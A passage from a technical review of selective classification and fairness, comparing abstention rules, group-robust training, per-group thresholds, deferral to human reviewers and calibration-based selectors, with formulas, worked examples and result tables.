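The curves might coincide because weighting can make a model's scores more extreme without changing its labels or the order of its confidence. This would be true of perfectly fitted models if $\Delta$ were a function of the input plus symmetric noise of constant size, as in the synthetic task. Any difference between the curves must then come from imperfect fit. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when a model can predict the costs from its inputs. On the plant images, weighting raised NEC with fixed features but lowered it from 9.34% to 8.77% when they retrained the whole network.

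The Jigsaw comments come from the Civil Comments archive, which also supplied the data for the two group DRO experiments on toxicity. In these datasets, examples of the rarer class tend to have lower costs, so cost weighting reduces the influence of toxic comments. Inverse-frequency class weights increase that influence and shift the scores upward, so the near-identical curves don't show that reweighting is safe on this data.

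### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a robust objective in which the worst case is a small change to each input. For every training image, an attack searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the model then learns from the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \text{loss}_\theta(x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

A common limit $\varepsilon$ on adversarial attacks lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Early work treated abstention as part of the defense. *ATRO* (2020) trained a classifier and a rejection function together against such attacks, and *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) also penalized the model when an attack only made it abstain.

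*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest comparison with ordinary training. It covers 71 existing adversarially trained models and ordinary counterparts trained for the study. The robust models were less confident in their errors, even on unaltered images, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both kinds of model. The robust models had a clear advantage under the type of attack used in their training. On unaltered ImageNet images, the ordinary model did best, though this comparison involved few models and used precision-recall curves, which also depend on accuracy.

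*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that some robust models were less confident in their correct answers on unaltered images than in their errors on adversarially altered ones. If a system received both kinds of image, a single confidence threshold would tend to defer those correct answers before the errors.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares seven robust methods trained on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. They include standard adversarial training and IKL-AT, which also penalizes differences between predictions on the original and altered images. IKL-AT had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training, averaged over original and attacked images (69.9% against 68.1%), but a slightly worse average area under the curve (8.00 against 7.85).

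Their area counts the remaining errors as a share of all inputs instead of the inputs kept, so it depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random error, the area is

$$\frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-A)$$

Solving for $A$ separates the two. The table averages the published results over four kinds of image augmentation.

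| | Adversarial training | IKL-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original images | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy, attacked images | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Area × 100, original images | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Area × 100, attacked images | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Implied $A$, original images | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Implied $A$, attacked images | 0.97 | 0.92 |

IKL-AT ranks its errors by confidence less well on both original and attacked images. On attacked images, the area under its risk-coverage curve is still smaller because its higher accuracy outweighs the poorer ranking. On original images, it has no accuracy advantage large enough to offset the poorer ranking.

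Sournac and colleagues found that all the strong baselines had to reject many images to meet a strict error target. At 5% risk under attack, three of them kept between 18% and 26% of the images. Even a perfect ranking could have kept only 53% to 58%, since the models got about half of the attacked images wrong. The researchers propose a training loss that also limits how much an attack can change the model's evidence for each class. It raised average accuracy to 71.8% and cut the average area to 6.5, so better robustness need not come with a worse ranking. Their benchmark includes no model trained without adversarial training, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself helps or harms abstention.

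### How far the comparison with group DRO goes

Label smoothing, cost weighting and adversarial training, like group DRO, train the model as if it had to answer every example. None of them rewards it for giving its errors the lowest confidence. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't either, but it is lowest when the model's scores equal the true probabilities, which give the best order for abstention. Changing the loss can remove that benefit without affecting full-coverage accuracy.

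The resemblance is weaker in the shape of the curve. Smoothing made risk fall more slowly as coverage decreased, but the predictions the models deferred were still worse overall than the ones they kept. At 10% coverage of the combined set, the smoothed ResNet-50 got at most 3.8% of the accepted ordinary images wrong, compared with about 23% for such a network on ImageNet at full coverage. None of these studies reports pooled error rising above its full-coverage value, which Surana reported for group DRO.

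Label smoothing harms the confidence ranking only if the model fits some inputs badly, so a better fit should reduce the problem. Group weights can reverse the ranking even in a perfectly fitted model, because they move the point at which it is least confident. Adversarial training weights every example equally and keeps its label, so it causes no such shift.

Cost weighting is closest to group DRO in form, since both multiply each example's loss by a weight, but its risk-coverage curves mostly stayed close to those of standard training. Cost weighting gives the most influence to examples with a clear label, while group DRO gives it to groups whose loss remains high, which can include groups whose labels are hard to predict from the input.

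## Abstention rules built for worst-group error

Group DRO and reweighted training change the model but not the abstention rule, so the model still answers whenever its confidence exceeds one fixed threshold. That rule is optimal for average error but can be poor for worst-group error. When the groups are sets of labels, changing the rule can improve worst-group error about as much as robust training does, without retraining the model.

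### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ has label $y$. Giving the most likely label has an expected cost of $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$, so abstaining is cheaper exactly when

$$\max_y \eta_y(x) < 1-c$$

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analyzed in 1970, abstains when the probability of a wrong prediction is higher than the cost of abstaining, with the cost of an error set to 1. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, with two classes and an abstention cost of 0.2, the rule predicts positive above a probability of 0.8, predicts negative below 0.2 and abstains in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, so the estimates only have to be accurate near the two thresholds.

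The rule minimizes the average cost because that cost is a sum over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't change the cost of any other. In practice, a system has to use estimated probabilities, and if they are wrong, the rule is no longer guaranteed to minimize the average cost. Franc and colleagues describe attempts since 2000 to improve the rule in that case by using a separate threshold for each class.

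A group's selective risk is its accepted errors divided by its accepted inputs, rather than a sum over inputs, so deferring one input changes how much the others count. If a group has ten accepted inputs and two are wrong, deferring a correct one raises its risk from 20% to about 22%. In a group with 1,000 accepted inputs and the same risk, deferring a correct one makes almost no difference, but Chow's rule treats both deferrals alike.

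### The best rule for balanced error

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, derive the optimal rule for balanced error, the average of the groups' error rates. Their groups are sets of labels, such as common and rare classes. With $K$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$, a classifier $h$ and a cost $c$ for abstaining, the quantity to minimize is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k P\big(h(x)\ne y \mid \text{accepted},\, y\in G_k\big) + c\,P(\text{abstain})$$

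Let $\alpha_k$ be $K$ times the share of all inputs that belong to group $k$ and that the model accepts, and let $[y]$ be the group of label $y$. The optimal classifier picks the label with the largest $\eta_y(x)/\alpha_{[y]}$, and it abstains when

$$\max_y \frac{\eta_y(x)}{\alpha_{[y]}} \;<\; \sum_{y'}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{[y']}}-\mu_{[y']}\Big)\eta_{y'}(x) - c$$

The numbers $\mu_k$ adjust how readily the rule accepts each group. Rearranging makes their role clearer. The model abstains when

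$$\sum_{y'\ne h(x)}\frac{\eta_{y'}(x)}{\alpha_{[y']}} \;-\; \sum_{y'}\mu_{[y']}\,\eta_{y'}(x) \;>\; c$$

The first sum is the expected penalty for a wrong answer, which weighs errors more heavily in groups with few accepted inputs. The second is a credit for answering, since each accepted input from a group enlarges the denominator of that group's error rate. Differentiating the objective gives $\mu_k = e_k/\alpha_k$, where $e_k$ is the group's selective risk, so the credit is largest for small groups with high selective risk. The rule uses every class probability because each helps indicate which group the input belongs to.

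When there are two classes and each forms a group, the rule reduces to one threshold for each predicted class. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 800 each have a 1% chance of being toxic, 100 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. Both rules in the table defer 100 of these comments.

| | Chow's rule | Balanced-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| 800 comments at 1% | pass | pass |
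| 100 comments at 30% | pass | defer |
| 100 comments at 60% | defer | flag |
| Error on accepted toxic comments | 38 of 38 (100%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) |
| Error on accepted harmless comments | 0 of 862 (0%) | 40 of 832 (4.8%) |
| Balanced error | 50% | 8.3% |
| Plain error | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Chow's rule defers the comments with a 60% toxicity probability because they have the lowest confidence, but they are the only ones it would have flagged. The other rule uses the formula with $c = 0.1$, with $\alpha = 0.136$ and $\mu = 0.87$ for toxic comments and $\alpha = 1.66$ and $\mu = 0.03$ for harmless ones. It flags comments with a toxicity probability above 33%, passes those below 2% and defers the rest. This cuts balanced error to a sixth but adds ten plain errors.

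Training with class-balanced weights and then applying Chow's rule would defer the same 100 comments here. An ideally weighted model's confidence would be 0.93 for the comments at 60%, 0.91 for those at 1% and 0.80 for those at 30%. Minimizing balanced error therefore partly requires the same shift in the odds that can ruin an ordinary risk-coverage curve. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the two approaches still differ in general. Weighted training uses each group's share of all inputs, whereas the optimal rule uses its share of the accepted inputs, and the cost $c$ enters the two formulas differently.

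### Why worst-group error calls for a random choice

In the example, the balanced-error rule leaves the error on toxic comments at 11.8%. Also flagging the 100 deferred comments would lower that to 8.2% but raise the error on harmless comments to 12.2%. A rule that treats comments of equal probability the same way cannot bring the higher of the two error rates below 11.8%.

Randomization can bring the error rates of the two groups close together. If the system flags 60 of those 100 comments at random and defers the other 40, the error is 9.3% on toxic comments and 9.4% on harmless ones. Coverage also rises from 90% to 96%.

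Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for worst-group error, and for other non-linear functions of the group error rates, the best solution chooses at random among at most $K+1$ pairs, each made up of a classifier and an abstention rule. All the pairs have the same form as the balanced-error solution, but each has its own coefficients. A drawback of randomizing is that two people with identical records could be treated differently.

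### A plug-in version and its results

The true probabilities and the best coefficients are unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues estimate both. Their plug-in method starts from an ordinary trained model and leaves it unchanged:

1. Choose a value for each $\mu_k$ from a short list, and start with a guess for each $\alpha_k$.
2. Put these values and the model's estimated probabilities into the formula, which gives a classifier and an abstention rule.
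3. Apply both to held-out examples and measure what share of all examples the rule accepts from each group.
4. Set each $\alpha_k$ to match that share, and repeat from step 2. The experiments use ten repetitions.
5. Do the same for every value of $\mu_k$ on the list, and keep the version with the lowest balanced error on held-out data.

With two groups, only the difference between the two $\mu$ values needs tuning, and the experiments use just three settings. The repeated update of $\alpha$ is a heuristic, but on CIFAR-100 an exhaustive search did only slightly better on test data (0.284 against 0.291, within the error margins).

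For worst-group error, an outer loop runs this procedure 25 times. After each run, it updates the group weights as group DRO does, but uses each group's error on accepted held-out examples instead of its training loss. Unlike training losses, these errors don't vanish when a large network fits all its training data. The convergence guarantee applies to a random choice among the 25 results, but the experiments use only the last one to make the comparison with other deterministic rules fair.

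The tests used long-tailed versions of three image datasets. Classes with at most 20 training images formed the "tail" group, which made up between 2% and 12% of the examples, and all other classes formed the "head." The table gives the areas under the curves of balanced error and worst-group error against rejection rate, in that order. Lower is better, and each figure is the average of five trials.

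| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, ordinary model | 0.509 / 0.883 | 0.409 / 0.685 | 0.131 / 0.162 |
| Classifier and rejector trained jointly | 0.483 / 0.785 | 0.526 / 0.784 | 0.200 / 0.246 |
| Chow's rule, class-balanced training | 0.359 / 0.570 | 0.213 / 0.274 | 0.111 / 0.114 |
| Chow's rule, group DRO | 0.325 / 0.333 | 0.197 / 0.211 | 0.110 / 0.117 |
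| Plug-in for balanced error | 0.292 / 0.416 | 0.205 / 0.248 | 0.108 / 0.118 |
| Plug-in for worst-group error | 0.287 / 0.321 | 0.198 / 0.213 | 0.108 / 0.113 |

The worst-group plug-in cuts the area under the worst-group risk-coverage curve by nearly two thirds on CIFAR-100 and more than two thirds on ImageNet, compared with Chow's rule on the same ordinary model. It performs roughly as well as group DRO, since the 95% intervals for worst-group error overlap on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and touch on iNaturalist. Chow's rule is still best for overall error, as the theory predicts.

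The group DRO baseline also shows that robust training and abstention are compatible, which is further evidence against generalizing from Surana's toxicity result. But a small area under the risk-coverage curve doesn't prove that error falls as the model abstains more. The baseline also used a version of group DRO modified for datasets with many classes.

A larger difference between these tests and the experiments on spurious correlations is how groups are defined. The tests use rare classes, whose probabilities a classifier already estimates. In the spurious-correlation experiments, a group such as waterbirds on land combines a label with a background, and an ordinary bird classifier doesn't estimate the probability of the background. The same derivation would work with a model that estimated the probability of every combination, but training such a model requires group labels, as group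 DRO does.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A simpler rule keeps the model's confidence score but gives each group its own threshold. These thresholds can equalize coverage or selective risk across groups, but generally not both, because each group has its own risk-coverage curve and the threshold that sets a group's coverage also sets its risk.

The earlier example of two groups with Gaussian margins and full-coverage accuracies of 95% and 70% also illustrates the trade-off.

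| Thresholds | Coverage, stronger group | Coverage, weaker group | Risk, stronger group | Risk, weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (τ = 1) | 74% | 38% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Set for equal coverage | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Set for equal risk | 100% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Equalizing coverage across groups gives the weaker group more answers than the shared threshold does, but more of them are wrong. Equalizing risk instead leaves that group with hardly any answers. A system could equalize both coverage and risk only by withholding some of its best answers from the stronger group, which would benefit neither group.

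Separate thresholds also require each input's group to be available at test time, along with enough held-out examples from each group. A hospital may have a patient's age on record, but a group defined by the true label is unavailable because the system has to predict that label. The system can use the predicted label instead, as in the comment example with two thresholds.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention falls disproportionately on small subgroups. When the prediction for a small subgroup is uncertain, the paper's alternative method chooses one consistent with the broader subgroups that contain that subgroup, and abstains only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

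A separate confidence threshold for each group can't remove that group's confident errors unless the model abstains on nearly all of the group's other examples. Per-identity thresholds failed on the toxicity data for this reason.

### Many overlapping groups

Separate thresholds are also awkward when groups overlap. An older woman with diabetes belongs to at least three groups, and their thresholds may differ. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, handle overlapping groups by correcting the probabilities and then applying the same cut-offs to everyone.

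The method adds abstention to omniprediction, which trains one predictor to serve many loss functions. For each loss, a fixed formula converts the predicted probability into an action, with no further training. At probability $p$, the formula compares the lowest expected loss from answering with the expected loss from abstaining, and the probabilities at which it abstains always form a single interval. The guarantee requires a multicalibrated predictor, whose probabilities are approximately right within each of a chosen collection of overlapping subsets.

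This requirement matters because an omnipredictor can still give misleading probabilities. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor's average prediction need not even match the average outcome.

On 10,000 synthetic examples with an abstention cost of 0.2, a single omnipredictor answered 52.7% of inputs at a total loss of 0.139. Decision trees trained specifically for that cost answered 3.8% at a loss of 0.194. This experiment tests adaptation to different costs and provides no evidence about fairness between groups.

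Casacuberta and Kanade set two conditions for abstention with groups, using a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model's wrong answers may make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. Within every group, the model may abstain only slightly more often than the best selective classifier for that group, chosen from those in a fixed class of simple classifiers that make no errors when they answer.

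The method needs a predictor that is calibrated overall and whose average error is close to zero on every overlap between a group and the region a simple classifier picks out. The system then answers only when the predicted probability is at most $\varepsilon$ or at least $1-\varepsilon$. The groups must be identifiable from the input, so this approach doesn't cover groups defined by the true label either.

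The guarantee is strong on abstention but weaker on error. It limits wrong answers to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, so a group that makes up a share $s$ of the population can get wrong answers on up to $\varepsilon/s$ of its inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that limit is 5% for a group that makes up 20% of the population, and 100%, which is no protection, for a group that makes up 1%. The error rate among the group's accepted inputs can be higher than $\varepsilon/s$, because the limit counts abstentions in the denominator.

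The theorem is also demanding, since it requires average errors within $\varepsilon^2/8$, or about 0.00001 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Where annotators often disagree, as they do about toxic comments, even the best classifier that never errs may have to abstain on almost every input, so matching its abstention rate is a weak guarantee.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that gives 5% error on a validation set may give 7% in use, because the validation set is a finite sample. Conformal methods choose thresholds that allow for this sampling error, assuming that validation and deployment data come from the same distribution. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines such a method with abstention. The system outputs a set of labels, which counts as an error if it leaves out the true one. One threshold determines which inputs to accept and guarantees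 a minimum coverage. A second makes the label sets large enough to keep the expected loss among accepted inputs below a target.

Selecting inputs by confidence complicates the proof, since the accepted validation examples may no longer be comparable with an accepted new input. One version of the method makes them comparable again by including the new input when it sets the first threshold, so it must recompute that threshold for every new input. The other version computes both thresholds once and adds a safety margin. On CIFAR-10, with 70% coverage and a target error rate of 10%, the second version had an error rate of about 9.6% over 100 repetitions. To reach that rate, it gave each accepted image an average of 2.5 labels.

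The guarantee does not hold per group. It limits the average over all accepted inputs, so a group that makes up 5% of them could have 100% error while the rest have 5.3%, and the system would still meet its 10% target. Running the procedure separately for each group would close that gap but needs a lot of data. One part of the safety margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. At $\delta = 0.1$, this is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples but 15 points for 83, the size of the smallest identity group in Surana's test set. A margin that wide would usually leave no feasible threshold at all.

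In binary tasks, controlling the error of label sets adds little to controlling abstention, because a set that contains both labels rules out neither and is effectively an abstention.

### Deferral to people who also make mistakes

Chow's rule charges the same cost for every abstention. If a person takes over the deferred cases, the cost should include that person's errors, which may differ between groups. Let $m(x)$ be the model's chance of error on an input, $r(x)$ the reviewer's chance of error and $c$ the cost of the reviewer's time. Deferral then pays when

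$$m(x) > r(x) + c$$

Suppose a model is uncertain about 2,000 cases, half from each of two groups, and would get 15% wrong in each group. Reviewers would get 5% wrong in the first group and 25% in the second, perhaps because they know the second group's dialect less well. This example leaves out the time reviewers spend.

| Policy | Errors, first group | Errors, second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
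| Defer nothing | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Defer everything | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Defer only the first group | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The model and the reviewers have the same average error, so comparing averages gives no reason to prefer either. Assigning each group to whichever makes fewer errors on it removes a third of the errors. A risk-coverage curve can't show this because it leaves out what happens to cases after deferral. Deferring everything would look like an improvement for the second group on the curve, although the group's errors would rise from 150 to 250.

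Reviewers can also differ in the kind of mistake they make. In one example, Casacuberta and Kanade set a penalty of 0.3 for abstaining on a positive input and 0.1 for abstaining on a negative one. These penalties would suit a reviewer who misses 30% of toxic comments and wrongly removes 10% of harmless ones. The model should then defer comments with a toxicity probability between 12.5% and 75%. For a group where the reviewer's error rates are reversed, the interval runs from 25% to 87.5%. A comment with a toxicity probability of 20% should therefore be deferred only in the first case.

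Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, designed a system that refers cases to people partly because of group differences. It first searches held-out predictions for subgroups that seem to fare worse than comparable people. In their illustration, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of others with that degree. If a new case falls into such a subgroup, the system compares its prediction with the outcomes of similar individuals from favored and other groups. It then makes one of three decisions:

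- It keeps a prediction that looks fair and is confident.
- It defers a prediction that looks fair but is uncertain, and also one that looks unfair but is confident.
- It reverses a prediction that looks both unfair and uncertain.

Deferring confident predictions that look unfair improves on confidence thresholds because it can catch errors they would miss. The reviewer also sees why the system flagged the prediction as unfair. Lenders and colleagues report that the method reduces differences between groups in both error rates and favorable decisions among the cases it keeps.

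The reversals are harder to defend. Lenders and colleagues argue that a prediction that is neither fair nor certain is probably wrong. But if a binary model is calibrated for the people concerned, reversing a prediction made with 60% confidence raises the chance of error from 40% to 60%. The argument works better where the recorded outcomes themselves result from discrimination. The deferral rule also includes no estimate of the reviewer's error in each group, so it can move a case from the model to a person who is more likely to get it wrong.

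## Training models so that abstention helps every group

In five experiments, group DRO made the worst group's margins resemble the average, but its objective doesn't require this. Rules applied after training can use only the information left in the trained model's scores. Since 2021, researchers have also tried to make good abstention part of the training objective.

### Sufficiency

A neural network converts each input $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation $\Phi(x)$, and its last layer predicts from those numbers. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $D$ the group. The representation is sufficient if, for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

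$$P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(X), D=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(X), D=b)$$

The group provides no further information about the outcome once the representation is known. For example, if a network reduces a man's X-ray and a woman's X-ray to the same numbers, both patients must have the same chance of disease.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, applied this condition to abstention. With a sufficient representation, a model can produce scores that are calibrated by group, so that in every group, for example, 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 are positive. Lee and colleagues prove that, with such scores, raising the abstention threshold never lowers any group's accuracy or precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

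When a group is calibrated, its selective accuracy equals the average confidence of its accepted predictions, so the guarantee that perfect calibration gives for pooled risk holds for each calibrated group. Calibration within every group also means that each has at least 50% accuracy at full coverage, which rules out the pattern Jones and colleagues found on CelebA.

A model can be calibrated on every group and still be more accurate on some than on others. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, each group's accuracy on the accepted examples lies between 90% and 100%, so two groups can differ by up to 10 points. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) makes the similar point that, in classification without abstention, thresholding even the true probabilities generally gives groups unequal precision.

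The guarantee also does not cover groups defined partly by the label, such as the worst groups in the experiments of Jones and colleagues. In an invented example, 900 comments mention one religion; 800 each have a 5% chance of being toxic, 100 each have a 70% chance, and the model's scores equal those probabilities.

| | Error on all 900 comments' group | Error on its toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
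| Full coverage | 70 of 900 (7.8%) | 40 of 110 (36%) |
| Threshold 0.8 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

Abstention helps the group as a whole, as the theorem implies. But the model classifies all the accepted comments as harmless, so it gets every toxic comment among them wrong.

### A penalty for differences between groups

To encourage sufficiency, Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss. They train a separate small classifier for each group on the shared representation, then compare how well two of these classifiers predict each example's label:

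$$L_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log q_{d_i}\big(y_i \mid \Phi(x_i)\big) - \log q_{\tilde d_i}\big(y_i \mid \Phi(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $q_{d_i}$ is the classifier for the example's own group, and $q_{\tilde d_i}$ is the classifier for a group drawn at random in proportion to group size. If the example's own classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the example adds $\ln(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41. If both classifiers give the correct label the same probability, the example adds nothing.

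With exact group classifiers, the expected penalty is an upper bound on the conditional mutual information between outcome and group. This mutual information is zero only when the representation is sufficient. Small groups also have substantial influence on the penalty. If one of two groups makes up 10% of the data, its members draw the majority's classifier 90% of the time, while the majority's members draw the small group's classifier 10% of the time. Each group therefore supplies half of the comparisons between different classifiers.

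Starting from a pretrained model, each round of training has three steps:

1. Fit each group's classifier to that group's examples, using the current representation.
2. Update the representation to reduce the ordinary loss plus $\lambda L_R$, with $\lambda = 0.7$ in the experiments.
3. Update the final classifier, which all groups share, on the ordinary loss alone.

The trained model doesn't need group labels to predict or abstain. However, its final classifier must still learn calibrated scores, because a sufficient representation allows them but doesn't guarantee them.

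Lee and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. One of these, Adult, contains census records with income as the label. They made it strongly imbalanced by removing all but 50 of the positive examples for one sex. In the table, average accuracy is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, and the precision gap is the area between the two groups' precision curves.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: standard / group DRO / sufficiency | Precision gap: standard / group DRO / sufficiency |
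|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.931 / 0.911 / 0.887 | 0.220 / 0.116 / 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852 / 0.965 / 0.975 | 0.094 / 0.018 / 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | 0.888 / 0.944 / 0.943 | 0.026 / 0.013 / 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 / 0.933 / 0.934 | 0.064 / 0.080 / 0.031 |

The sufficiency penalty gave the smallest precision gap on every dataset. On Adult, it nearly eliminated a 22-point gap but lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points. On CheXpert-device, where group DRO widened the gap, the penalty halved it without lowering accuracy.

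The gains in average accuracy are less convincing. Sagawa and colleagues reported about 95% accuracy for standard training on CelebA at full coverage, and Jones and colleagues found that abstention raised it further. The baseline's area of 0.852 therefore suggests that it was poorly trained. The differences from group DRO on CelebA and Civil Comments are small, and the published values have no error margins.

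Precision also leaves out missed cases. If a shortcut-based model misses a patient who has fluid around the lung but no chest drain, the error doesn't affect the precision gap. The method may reduce such errors too, but the precision gap can't show whether it does.

### Monotonic selective risk in regression

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to models that predict a number. Such a model can abstain when its predicted variance is above a threshold, and its selective risk is the mean squared error of the predictions it makes. On a dataset of medical expenses, the researchers found that abstaining more often lowered this error for women, who were the majority, but raised it for men.

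They reproduced the problem with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, whose variance depends on the group:

- In the majority, 90% of the data, the variance is $0.1X_1 + 0.15X_2$.
- In the minority, it is $0.1X_1 + 0.15(1-X_2)$.

A model that isn't given the group as an input learns the pooled variance, $0.015 + 0.1X_1 + 0.12X_2$. When both inputs are zero, it estimates a variance of 0.015, while the minority's true variance is 0.15. As the threshold becomes stricter, the model therefore keeps the minority cases it predicts worst. Estimating the variance from $X_1$ alone fixes this but slightly raises the overall error.

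Shah and colleagues call the property they want monotonic selective risk. For every group $d$ and every pair of thresholds $\tau < \tau'$, it requires

$$E\big[(Y-f)^2 \mid g \le \tau, D=d\big] \;\le\; E\big[(Y-f)^2 \mid g \le \tau', D=d\big]$$

where $f$ is the prediction. In other words, no group's error may rise as coverage falls. They prove that this holds if $f$ is the true mean of the outcome given the representation, $g$ is its true variance given the representation, and the representation is sufficient. A weaker condition can replace sufficiency: the mean and variance of the outcome, given the representation, must be the same in every group.

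Under either condition, an input's expected squared error equals $g$ in every group. The inputs accepted at $\tau$ therefore have an average error of at most $\tau$. Loosening the threshold to $\tau'$ adds only inputs with an expected error above $\tau$, so this can't lower the average.

Each condition has its own regularizer. For sufficiency, Shah and colleagues reuse the penalty of Lee and colleagues, but each group's model now predicts a Gaussian distribution. For the weaker condition, they compare squared errors and need no Gaussian assumption:

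$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\big(y_i - f_{\tilde d_i}(x_i)\big)^2 - \big(y_i - f_{d_i}(x_i)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $f_{d_i}$ is the prediction from the model for the example's own group, and $f_{\tilde d_i}$ is the prediction from the model for a randomly drawn group. The penalty encourages equal means. Applying the same penalty to a second network, which predicts the squared residuals, encourages equal variances.

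The table lists areas under the error-coverage curves, where lower is better, first without and then with the regularizer. The Crime dataset concerns violent crime rates in US communities, and its minority group consists of communities where at least 20% of residents are Black. IHDP contains simulated test scores for premature infants.

| Dataset and penalty | Overall error | Minority error | Gap between groups |
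|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, Gaussian | 0.0371 / 0.0195 | 0.0442 / 0.0167 | 0.0069 / 0.0052 |
| Insurance, squared error | 0.0142 / 0.0099 | 0.0175 / 0.0120 | 0.0079 / 0.0051 |
| Crime, Gaussian | 0.0075 / 0.0079 | 0.0345 / 0.0296 | 0.0309 / 0.0298 |
| Crime, squared error | 0.0101 / 0.0117 | 0.0442 / 0.0375 | 0.0272 / 0.0257 |
| IHDP treated infants, Gaussian | 0.3053 / 0.2435 | 0.3509 / 0.2849 | 0.2266 / 0.2034 |

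Minority error fell in every row, by 14% to 62%. Most of the individual differences are uncertain because the results varied considerably across five runs and the test sets are small. Insurance has about 200 test records, and the treated IHDP group has fewer than 30. On Crime, the gap between groups barely changed, and the squared-error penalty raised overall error by 16%.

Trained networks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, so their curves need not be monotonic. On the Insurance dataset, the minority's error stayed roughly flat with the Gaussian penalty and tended to fall with the squared-error penalty. On the Crime dataset with two groups, abstention tended to lower both groups' error even without a penalty. When Shah and colleagues split the communities into three groups, the unregularized model failed for the group with the largest Black population share, and the penalty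 corrected this.

### Training the selector for calibration

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model, the selector, to decide when to use it. Their aim is selective calibration, which means that the probabilities are correct among the accepted inputs. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the positive class and $g(x)=1$ means that the selector accepts the input, the condition is

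$$P\big(Y=1 \mid f(X)=\alpha,\; g(X)=1\big) = \alpha$$

for every probability $\alpha$ that occurs among the accepted inputs.

A calibrated selector should accept a case if its probability estimate is reliable, even if the outcome is uncertain. This differs from selecting cases for a low error rate. For example, if a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" has a 30% chance of being wrong, so a confidence threshold may withhold it. But a reliable estimate of 30% could change the patient's treatment.

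Fisch and colleagues give a simple setting in which the two goals conflict. The classifier's predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are correct for inputs with a certain feature. For the rest, the true probability is higher by a fixed amount, capped at 1. The figures below use a difference of 0.2 and assume that half of the inputs have the feature.

| Inputs accepted | Error rate | Calibration error |
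|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 0.09 |
| The most confident half | 14.5% | 0.08 |
| The half with the feature | 25% | 0 |

Selecting inputs with a confidence threshold nearly halves the error but leaves calibration almost as bad as before. Selecting them by the feature instead hardly reduces the error, though it makes the probabilities exact.

The training objective penalizes pairs of accepted examples whose predicted probabilities are similar and both far from their labels. This objective is an upper bound on the selective calibration measure, used because it is easier to optimize. But it doesn't reach zero for calibrated predictions when outcomes are uncertain. A calibrated probability of 0.3 has an expected squared distance of 0.21 from the label, compared with 0.03 for a calibrated probability of 0.03. Training therefore still pushes the selector somewhat toward accepting confident predictions.

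### Simulated shifts and the training loop

A selector trained on familiar data may fail when the data change. Fisch and colleagues don't know which changes will occur, so they simulate many. For photographs, they combine random alterations such as rotation, shearing and contrast adjustment. For lung scans, they randomly vary how much of the data comes from each hospital.

The selector is a small network. Its inputs include the classifier's confidence and several measures of how unusual an example is. Each training step works as follows:

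1. Draw 32 random perturbations.
2. Apply each one to a sample of 1,024 examples, which gives 32 shifted datasets.
3. Measure the selective calibration error on each dataset at the required coverage.
4. Keep the four datasets with the highest error.
5. Update the selector to reduce its loss on those four, with an extra term that discourages it from rejecting everything.

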